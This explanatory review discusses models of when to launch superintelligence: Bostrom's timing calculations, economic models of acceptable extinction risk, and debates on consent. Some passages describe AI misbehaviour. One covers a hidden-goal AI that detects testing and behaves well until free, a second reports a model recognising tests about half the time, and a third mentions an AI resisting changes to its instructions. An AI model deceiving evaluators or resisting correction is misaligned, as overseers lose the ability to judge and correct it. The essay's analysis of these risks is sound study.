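The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1/m₁ years that follow. Here p₀ is the initial risk and g is the fraction of the remaining risk that research removes each year. The rate r equals −ln(1 − g), which turns a yearly fraction into a continuous rate. E(t) is highest at

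t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. For an initial risk of 50% and yearly progress of 10%, r is 0.105 and the expression is 0.5 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 2.7. Its logarithm is 0.99, and dividing that by 0.105 gives 9.4 years. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Initial risk | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
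| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Now | Now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | Now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Launch once the risk is down to | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Waits are short when progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and often short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high and research is slow but still worth waiting for. With no progress at all, the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and by the formula, launching immediately is better even at a 95% risk. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, draws attention to such cases. At a 99% risk that nothing could reduce, never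 launching would be better.

The last row doesn't depend on the initial risk, as long as that risk is above the figure shown. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone who puts the initial risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 95% should both launch when the risk falls to 19%, though the second would expect to wait six years longer. The rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured, has a much larger effect on the risk people end up accepting.

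### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then applies a discount rate of 3% a year, because people often care less about benefits the later they come. This is in addition to the chance of dying first, which the model already includes. Discounting shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the original 40 years to about 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as what people already have, instead of 35 times as valuable, so the highest risk worth taking in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%.

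He next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Impatience then favours an earlier launch, because people also dislike waiting for the better life to begin. With an initial risk of 50% and yearly progress of 10%, discounting at 3% shortens the best wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years. If life stays equally good, the same discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

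The prospect of a better life after the launch justifies launching earlier, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people in this case should still wait 3.6 years. They would want the best chance of surviving both until the launch and through it, and safety research would at first raise that chance faster than ordinary deaths lowered it.

Finally, Bostrom allows for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power of 0.74. Doubling that length then raises the value by only 67%, so a person should refuse the coin toss.

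The next table gives the best wait under each set of assumptions when the initial risk is 50%. Each of the first four rows keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last row goes back to the basic model but assumes success adds only 20 years of life.

| Assumptions | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model | Now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 29 years | 11 years | 3.9 years |
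| Later life twice as good | Now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Caution about losing what one has | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |
| Basic model, but only 20 extra years | 74 years | 20 years | 5.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the best date but that modest delays are still generally best. This holds when safety research is fast, but when it is slow, the best date ranges from now to several decades away, depending on how impatient people are and how much better they expect life to become.

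### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once AGI exists, so he thinks it is unrealistic to assume, as we have so far, that a year of research is equally useful whenever it takes place. Researchers today can study only the forerunners of AGI. With AGI, they could examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then slower progress for several years after researchers have solved the easier problems. After that, only fundamental research would remain, and progress would be very slow.

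For example, suppose developers reach AGI when the risk of launching it is 50%. Research cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and 5% a year after that. The risk falls to about 33% after four months and 25% after sixteen. By the basic rule, a rate of 5% a year justifies waiting only while the risk is above 32%, so the developers should launch at sixteen months. If the risk had started at 80%, it would still be 40% at that point, and they should wait another four and a half years.

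The same sixteen months of research would reduce the risk much less if done before AGI existed. If research cut the risk by 5% a year, it would fall from 50% to only about 47%.

Bostrom therefore concludes that it may be best to reach AGI sooner and then pause, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If a decision-maker can tolerate only so much delay in total, it makes sense to use that delay when safety research achieves most. In one of his scenarios, AGI would normally be five years away, but the best plan is to launch it only 1.3 years from now.

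The argument assumes that hurrying doesn't make the system more dangerous. In the example above, with a sixteen-month pause either way, reaching AGI immediately instead of in five years would raise life expectancy by about 5%. But if hurrying led to a worse design and raised the initial risk from 50% to 57%, the gain would disappear. The strategy also requires developers to be able to pause once they reach AGI. A company a few weeks ahead of its rivals would have only those weeks for its pause, unless the others agreed to wait too. Bostrom himself lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

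Events during the pause could change its best length. AI systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make biological weapons or help start a war. In the basic model, with an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, doubling the yearly risk of death would cut the best wait from 9.4 to 4.3 years.

Better medicine would lengthen the wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, five years from now, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% without AGI. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI and face about the same risk of dying as they do now in less than ten. Specialised medical AI would thus help people who want a long life both by treating them and by making it less dangerous to wait. But even if people stopped ageing before the launch, they might not wait for ever. With 10% progress, a 3% discount rate and life after the launch twice as good, they should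 launch after about 14 years, at a risk of 11%.

### Letting the evidence set the date

Developers may not know how dangerous their system is when they first build it, so Bostrom supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test. The chance of failing equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 60% of the time.

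By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. Passing lowers the estimate to about 24%, because safe systems pass more often, while failing raises it to about 64%. A few test results can separate terrible systems from reasonably safe ones, but they can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk very well.

Developers who can run tests should decide how much evidence they need before launching, rather than fix a launch date. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it fails. In Bostrom's calculations, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two, but takes longer if the system was very risky to begin with. Testing improves the expected outcome either by bringing the launch forward or by lowering the risk at launch. He points out that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

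It also matters whether the system can tell it is being tested. An AI with a hidden goal might behave well until it was free to act, so it would pass every test, and its developers would become more confident with each result. When the risk is deliberate deception, tests could therefore be least informative when the danger is greatest. Bostrom's model excludes this possibility, since in it the most dangerous systems fail tests most often.

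### Old and young want different dates

An average of 40 remaining years hides large differences between people. In a rich country, death rates double about every eight years after the age of 30. If a launch today would be 50% likely to kill everyone and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, an 80-year-old there who wanted to live as long as possible should want to wait about two and a half years, when the risk would be 38%. A 20-year-old with the same aim should want to wait about 28 years, until the risk was about 2.5%.

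People who are poor, seriously ill or unhappy also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Bostrom therefore thinks that prioritarians, who give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, should favour an earlier date than people who count everyone's interests equally.

Poor countries have younger populations, which could weaken this argument because young people can wait longer. Bostrom replies that their youth doesn't fully make up for their shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in average remaining years of life among people alive now is much smaller, but people in the richest countries still have more years left.

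A prioritarian also has to decide whether old people count as badly off, because they have little time left, or as well off, because they have already had a long life. Bostrom rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim merely because he is younger. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of each person's life. In rich countries that may favour older people slightly, since today's children can expect to live longer thanks to decades of medical progress.

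He compares whole lives as they would go if nobody launched superintelligence. A failed launch would kill every child then alive, and those children would be a new group of worst-off people. A prioritarian who considered how lives actually turned out, as well as people's prospects beforehand, would give those deaths great weight. So whether priority for the worst off favours haste depends partly on how large the risk of a failed launch still is.

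Some people's interests include the welfare of those they love. An old woman might accept a later date for advanced AI for the sake of her grandchildren, and they might accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes may roughly cancel out.

### How much depends on the inputs

Several readers thought 1,400 years was an arbitrary figure, and one suggested that a million would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that even a high risk could raise life expectancy. But a longer lifespan would not make an immediate launch best in nearly every case. With an initial risk of 50% and yearly progress of 10%, replacing 1,400 years with an infinite lifespan shortens the best wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years, while replacing it with 60 years more than doubles the wait. The best wait depends much more on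 whether superintelligence could stop ageing at all than on how long people would live without ageing.

Bostrom's basic model makes the first years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are. It turns an average of 40 remaining years into a 2.5% chance of dying every year, starting now. But only about 63 million of 8.2 billion people, or 0.77%, die each year, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. At a constant 0.77%, the best wait in the same case would be about 20 years, and people should launch at a risk of 6% instead of 19%. The true figure is somewhat lower than 20 years because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. In the example of a pause after AGI arrives, the pause would lengthen from sixteen months to more than a decade if research kept removing 5% of the risk a year.

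This large change in the answer comes only from counting present deaths more accurately. It doesn't depend on future generations or on any special concern about extinction.

Uncertainty about safety progress is another reason to wait. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and progress is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching at once gives the average person 700 more years. Waiting 9.4 years gives about 910 if progress is fast and about 610 if it is slow. That averages about 760, so waiting is better on average, even though launching at once would be better if progress is slow. People would do better still if they could find out during the wait which rate was right.

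The model also includes no outcome of a launch worse than death. Some readers pointed out that an AI, or a small group in control of one, might keep people alive in misery. Medicine that could extend happy lives by centuries could also extend miserable ones. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch were good, the highest risk worth taking, compared with never launching, would fall from 97% to just under 49%.

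Bostrom uses p(doom) to mean the probability that AI causes human extinction, and he notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If it had a 50% chance of sparing people, p(doom) would be only 50% even if misalignment were certain. How much this helps his case depends on what life would be like for the people it spared.

### Is 97% a trade of lives?

The most direct moral objection came from a reader who noticed a footnote where Bostrom says that p(doom) could, more generally, be the expected share of the population that dies at launch. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years, which is more than the 40 expected without superintelligence. The reader thought nearly everyone would find the plan horrifying, and that the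 gamble was worse if future generations mattered at all, since the plan would at least leave survivors to have children.

Bostrom answered that the first model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models add some of what it leaves out. He also thought there might be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology develop, even if the numbers were the same. The plan would also produce extremely unequal outcomes, which some people object to even when everyone has the same chance beforehand.

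As the reader pointed out, the reply addresses the 97% figure but not the whole objection. Every version of the model permits launching with some remaining risk, which can be translated into deaths in the same way. Launching at a 19% risk is then equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people so that the rest can live much longer. Most moral traditions forbid that, however many years it adds. A defender can say that nobody intends the deaths in a failed launch, which is an important difference. But a government that knowingly exposed everyone to a 19% chance of death would still need a better justification than a higher average lifespan, and it would have to explain what entitled it to decide for them.

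Other critics said the model doesn't even describe what living people want. Many want their children to be happy, the world to continue after them, or to live in a world they can understand, and a count of quality-adjusted years includes none of this. Bostrom replied that the paper discusses concern for children, and that concern for parents supports the opposite conclusion. He suggested that AI might help people understand the world better than most do now. He said the wish for humanity to survive needed a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

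The basic model leaves out people's concern for later generations, which could change the answer considerably. One reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they would then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. So someone who cares mostly about people alive today, and only a little about anyone later, may still want a much safer launch than the basic model implies.

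Critics also asked why the paper started from the person-affecting view. Häggström found its "single-minded focus on people alive today" very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. One commenter thought public policy shouldn't be based on a view that is indifferent to human extinction so long as the present generation does well, and noted that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and give little weight even to living people in other countries. Both points are fair, since public spending suggests that most people value the present more than the distant future, but not that they give the distant future no value, as the model does.

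Bostrom told readers that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible position, and that it was useful to work out each part separately. In a note at the top of the online version, he says that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors that the paper doesn't cover.

In the basic model, repeating the calculation each year doesn't postpone the launch forever, as another reader worried it could. Suppose the best plan today is to wait three years. Research lowers the risk during the first year, so next year's calculation gives a wait of two years, even if the new population also has 40 years left on average, and the launch takes place on the original date. Bostrom recognises that real people could still keep delaying. They may put off a launch they have already decided on, as a swimmer hesitates at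 the edge of cold water, and the people with power over it might always be young and healthy enough to prefer that it happen later.

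## What do economic models of the trade-off find?

Bostrom's 2026 models measure an AI launch by the years of life it adds and how good those years are. An AI that could stop ageing would probably also make people much richer, and several economists have asked how much risk the extra wealth would justify. Their answers range from about one in 100,000 to over 90%, and a few assumptions explain most of the difference.

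### Why extra years keep their value

Hall and Jones (2007) wanted to explain why people spend a growing share of their income on health. Someone who already owns two cars gains little from a third, but an extra year of life lets her enjoy everything she has for another year. Extra consumption therefore loses value quickly as people grow rich, while extra life does not.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, later applied this idea to AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that an economics journal published the following year, gives each year of life a utility, or measure of how good it is, of

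u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is a person's yearly consumption. The number γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so utility can never rise above the ceiling ū. Being dead has a utility of zero.

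Jones works out ū from what people pay for safety. American regulators value the life of a typical 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. If we count today's average consumption as 1 and set γ at 2, a year of life now has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7. Unlimited wealth would raise the utility of each year by only a sixth. If we ignore discounting, a person would gain more from living a fifth longer on the same income.

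### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones imagines a planner who chooses on everyone's behalf how long to run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. Each year the AI runs, it has a probability δ of killing everyone. Jones simplifies the mathematics by assuming that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then enjoy the higher consumption for ever.

Let g be the growth rate and v(c) the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year gains g and loses δ × v(c) on average, so the planner should stop when

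v(c) = g/δ.

With a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner should keep going until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, up from six today. With logarithmic utility, consumption must rise 55-fold to reach that point. If γ is 2, the value of life rises much faster with consumption, and a 57% increase is enough.

| γ | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
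| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below six, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the reasoning. Even so, a change from 1% to 2%, which is far smaller than the gaps between experts' estimates, could change the best choice from running the AI for forty years to never using it.

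Poorer people would accept more risk, because an extra dollar is worth more to them. For someone who lives on half the average American's consumption and whose γ is 2, a year of life is worth only two and a half times her annual consumption. Even at a yearly risk of 2%, she would want the AI to run for more than five years, accepting a total risk of about 10%.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In the second half of the paper, the planner faces a one-time risk of extinction when AI is launched. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. A successful launch either raises growth to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept.

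| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, replacing fast growth with infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how long people live. He discounts the future by 1% a year and adds the 1% annual chance of dying, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate cuts the total to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of good years a third more valuable. A launch with a 25% risk of extinction would then leave people no worse off on average, even if it made nobody richer.

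Jones doesn't calculate what happens if AI stops ageing altogether. Putting Bostrom's figure for people who don't age, a 0.07% chance of dying each year, into Jones's formula raises the limit from 29% to about 50%.

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite value, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use higher values of γ. Like Bostrom's model, his treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He concedes that many would disagree, which could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

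A planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if AI also halves the death rate. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (negative because the population is growing) cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case. In the second, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

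This result, like Bostrom's 97%, comes from comparing a launch now with no launch at all. If a safer route led to the same medicine a century later, most future generations would get it either way, and an early launch would benefit only the people who lived in between. Jones recognises that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further.

### Why another model refuses almost any risk

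Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion. They consider transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people. Disaster depends on four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and, if they don't, that it later fails to correct its goals when circumstances change (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent loss of control is

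p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. An AI might fail at the third stage because its makers told it to produce the things people want but left out one they need, such as oxygen or fresh water. It might fail at the fourth because rapid growth caused deadly pollution that nobody had foreseen, and the AI resisted any change to its instructions. Or it might stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

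Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can explode only after AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit it. In their model, people therefore can't have the greatest wealth without facing the greatest danger. If AI under human control could deliver most of the benefits, the planner would have a much easier choice.

In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and a takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come later, the planner should accept it only if it were at least 196 years away. If the risk kept growing as people became richer, even quite slowly, the planner should refuse. They conclude that if nobody can remove the risk, it may be better not to develop transformative AI at all.

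They attribute this to the ceiling on utility. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, the acceptable risk is 45% instead of 0.28%. If γ is 2, it is about 0.001%.

But Jones's utility also has a ceiling when γ is 2, and he allows a risk of 4.9%. Most of the gap comes from the level of consumption at which each model treats life as no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. By that measure, someone who spends $47,000 a year would still find life worth living on little more than a dollar a year. In their model, people are already so close to the ceiling that no amount of wealth could make them noticeably better off.

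In the preferred case, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas Jones's figure, based on what people pay for safety, is six. Using six and changing nothing else would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner test many values for growth, patience and γ, but not for the value of a year of life, so their results are less robust than they claim. Their planner also gains only wealth from AI, and the acceptable risk would be higher still if AI lengthened lives.

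### How much to spend on safety

Someone who expects AI to arrive whatever happens has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly GDP per head of $85,000.

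He then allows for safety spending not working very well. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Also counting as many future people as are alive now raises the figure to 29.5%. When he ran ten million simulations with different inputs and no weight on future people, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in about a third of them.

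These numbers are inconsistent. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at the value of life Jones uses. The model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the benefit, but only one year when calculating the cost. If the full cost were counted, 15.8% would be the right amount for a risk of 10%. At a risk of 1%, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount would be zero.

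Current spending may still be too low. Jones assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the trillionth, but in a small field the first billion probably achieves far more. Greaves and MacAskill roughly estimate that $1 billion of careful work would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Among 8.2 billion people, that would save 82,000 lives on average, at about $12,000 each. Even if the estimate were hundreds of times too optimistic, the money would be well spent by the standards American regulators use. But the estimate is little help in judging how useful hundreds of billions of dollars would be.

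Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of American GDP, or over $310 billion a year. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They prefer to base government policy on this analysis because the longtermist argument would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

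Growiec and Prettner get still larger figures. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption in their model grows by 30% a year, so living on an eighth of it would put people only about seven years behind. The figure is also the most the planner would give up for complete safety, which nobody knows how to achieve.

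### Waiting while other dangers build up

Waiting for safer AI leaves people exposed to wars, pandemics and other disasters that an aligned superintelligence might prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the risk from AI with these other risks year by year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by one percentage point. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points of risk a year, too little to justify hurrying. Delay reduces the total risk as long as all the non-AI dangers together add less than about one point a year.

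We can turn this comparison into a rule for when to launch. Suppose humanity has a constant yearly chance m of destroying itself, and a successful launch would remove that danger for good. If a launch at time t has a risk R(t) of catastrophe, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−mt) × (1 − R(t)).

This is highest when the launch's chance of success, 1 − R, is growing by a proportion m each year. Before then, research adds more safety than the background danger takes away. If research removes the remaining risk at a steady rate r, the time to launch is when

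R = m/(m + r).

Ord's estimates imply that causes other than AI have about a 7% chance of ending humanity's future this century, or roughly 0.07% a year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity should wait until that risk is about 0.7%. If the risk starts at 50%, this would take around 41 years.

Bostrom's basic model uses nearly the same formula, but m is each person's own yearly chance of dying, which he sets at 2.5%. Launch is therefore acceptable after only nine years, when the risk from AI is 19%. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch at a risk of about 9%. All three could agree on how dangerous the AI was and how fast it was improving, and still choose dates decades apart.

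The rule treats every successful launch as equally good and ignores the people who die during the wait. It also assumes the background danger stays the same, which may be wrong.

### Could faster growth make the world safer?

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) sets out the model that Thorstad criticised, in which the risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls as a society grows richer. The risk at any moment is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is consumption, H is the quantity of safety goods, and the exponents measure how strongly each affects the risk. If the exponents are equal, doubling both consumption and safety goods leaves the risk unchanged, so safety goods have to grow faster than consumption to reduce it.

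A revised version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), gives two reasons why speeding up technology might make a catastrophe less likely overall. First, society spends less time at each dangerous stage. A century of exposure to weapons with a 0.1% yearly risk of ending civilisation carries a total risk of nearly 10%. Developing an effective defence twice as fast would halve the exposure and cut the risk to about 5%. Second, as people get richer, they become more willing to give up consumption for safety, for the reason Hall and Jones identified.

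The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* criticises models in which a society that stops developing is perfectly safe, according to the abstract posted on Marginal Revolution (2025). It argues that if dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a fair criticism of Jones's *A.I. Dilemma*, in which a world without AI faces no danger of extinction.

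Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result concerns a speed-up across all technology, and it is a much weaker argument for hurrying towards superintelligence. Launching a superintelligence is what Bostrom calls a transition risk, which comes from the step itself, so people don't avoid it by taking the step sooner. A race to build AI also brings forward one danger without first making people rich enough to protect themselves. Growiec and Prettner add that an AI with fixed goals might not spend more on human safety as the danger grew. If ordinary growth will eventually make the world safer, humanity also has less need of a superintelligence to do it and could wait longer before building one.

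### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in each case.

| Assumption | Change | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose welfare counts (launch after waiting, 10% yearly progress) | From present people's own lifespans to humanity's survival | 19% → 0.7% |
| Curvature of utility (Jones, 10% growth only) | γ from 1.01 to 2 | 35% → 4.9% |
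| Mortality gains (Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2) | From none to half the death rate | 4.9% → 29% |
| Discount rate (Jones, infinite consumption, γ = 2) | From 1% to −0.45% | 7.1% → 3.1% without longer lives; 30% → 91% with them |
| Value of a year of life (Growiec and Prettner, preferred case) | From 430 years' consumption to six | 0.28% → 16% |

The curvature of utility matters much less if AI lengthens lives. When AI brings only faster growth, raising γ from about 1 to 3 cuts Jones's limit from 35% to 1.9%, a factor of 18. When it also halves the death rate, the same change cuts the limit from 57% to 26.5%, a factor of about two. The answer depends more on how much longer AI would let people live, and on whether they could get the same medicine by waiting, than on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

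## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

In economic models, an imaginary planner makes the decision for everyone. In practice, a few companies are building the technology, and the people who might die if it goes wrong never appointed them. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, but a heart patient consents to a risk to her own life, whereas whoever launched a superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, including those who had refused.

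### Asking the passengers

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses a different comparison. You are in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and you could do so because the driver asked. The head of an AI company who releases a dangerous model has asked almost none of the people whose lives are at stake, and nobody can tell those people the odds.

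Saving five minutes matters far less than curing ageing, so the example doesn't show that advanced AI is a bad gamble. But suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and needs to reach the hospital across the canal. Jumping the canal might then be reasonable, though the driver would still owe the other passengers a say.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person state the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and he put his own limit at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release had a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Agreeing to the first release would not mean agreeing to the rest.

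### Consent without a veto

In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse treatment. If each of the world's eight billion people could veto any technology that affected them, one refusal would stop it, and Häggström accepts that such a rule would have halted the progress that made the world rich. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything weaker shouldn't count as informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out. Häggström therefore concludes that the medical standard doesn't fit AI, and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

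In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström describes the earlier paper as a demand for informed consent, which is too loose a summary. He also makes the demand more specific, and now wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

Even if 70% of the world agreed to a launch, about 2.5 billion people would face a danger they had rejected. Majority rule is a reasonable way to settle a question when one answer has to bind everyone. But a decision to wait also binds everyone, and Häggström requires a majority only for going ahead. He could defend the difference by arguing that people can vote again after a year of waiting but not after extinction. However, waiting is just as final for the people who die during that year.

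Consent also requires information. A heart surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients died, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before, and tests of weaker systems are becoming harder to interpret. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), outside testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Voters could still decide what to do, but if they agreed to go ahead, they would be accepting a risk that even the experts don't know.

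### Nobody agreed to die of old age

The best reply to Häggström is that people don't consent to the deaths that delay causes either. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* describes the "invisible graveyard", the term that advocates of faster progress use for everyone it could have saved. A majority that banned superintelligence would also be choosing for a minority, including people with months to live who would gladly take the risk. In a world where most people are young, the old and the sick might lose every vote on the matter, although they have the most to gain from an early launch.

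One answer is that failing to save people is different from killing them. A scientist who retires early wrongs nobody, even if her next discovery would have saved thousands, but a surgeon who walks out mid-operation wrongs the patient. A developer who stops work is more like the scientist. A government ban is harder to defend this way, because it stops willing developers from offering people something they want.

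Seliger (2024), in *The dead and dying at the gates of oncology clinical trials*, argues for letting people take such risks. He wrote it while dying of cancer, in reply to someone who had said that the Food and Drug Administration's main job was to stop unsafe drugs from injuring patients. An unsafe drug could do little to him that the cancer wouldn't do anyway, and what doctors learned from his case might save the next patient. This is a powerful argument for giving him an untested drug, but it would be much weaker if the drug might start an epidemic in his street, and a superintelligence is more like a drug of that kind.

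Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the dying would gain anything from haste, because they expect a superintelligence built soon to kill the people it was supposed to save. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they recommend ordinary medical research, specialised AI and preserving people's brains after death. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Their advice is sound if catastrophe is nearly certain. But if the risk were 5%, a woman with a year to live and no other treatment in sight would have much better prospects if a superintelligence were launched than if her brain were frozen, since nobody yet knows how to revive a frozen brain.

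Others object that Häggström's standard would condemn ordinary life. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that we endanger other people whenever we drive to work, and that someone who plays outside might catch the disease that ends humanity. Häggström agrees that tiny risks need no permission. He says he wouldn't object to a driving manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of killing him, and he thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. So both accept that people may sometimes endanger others, but they disagree about how large the risk from AI is and where the limit should lie. Häggström puts the current risk at a double-digit percentage.

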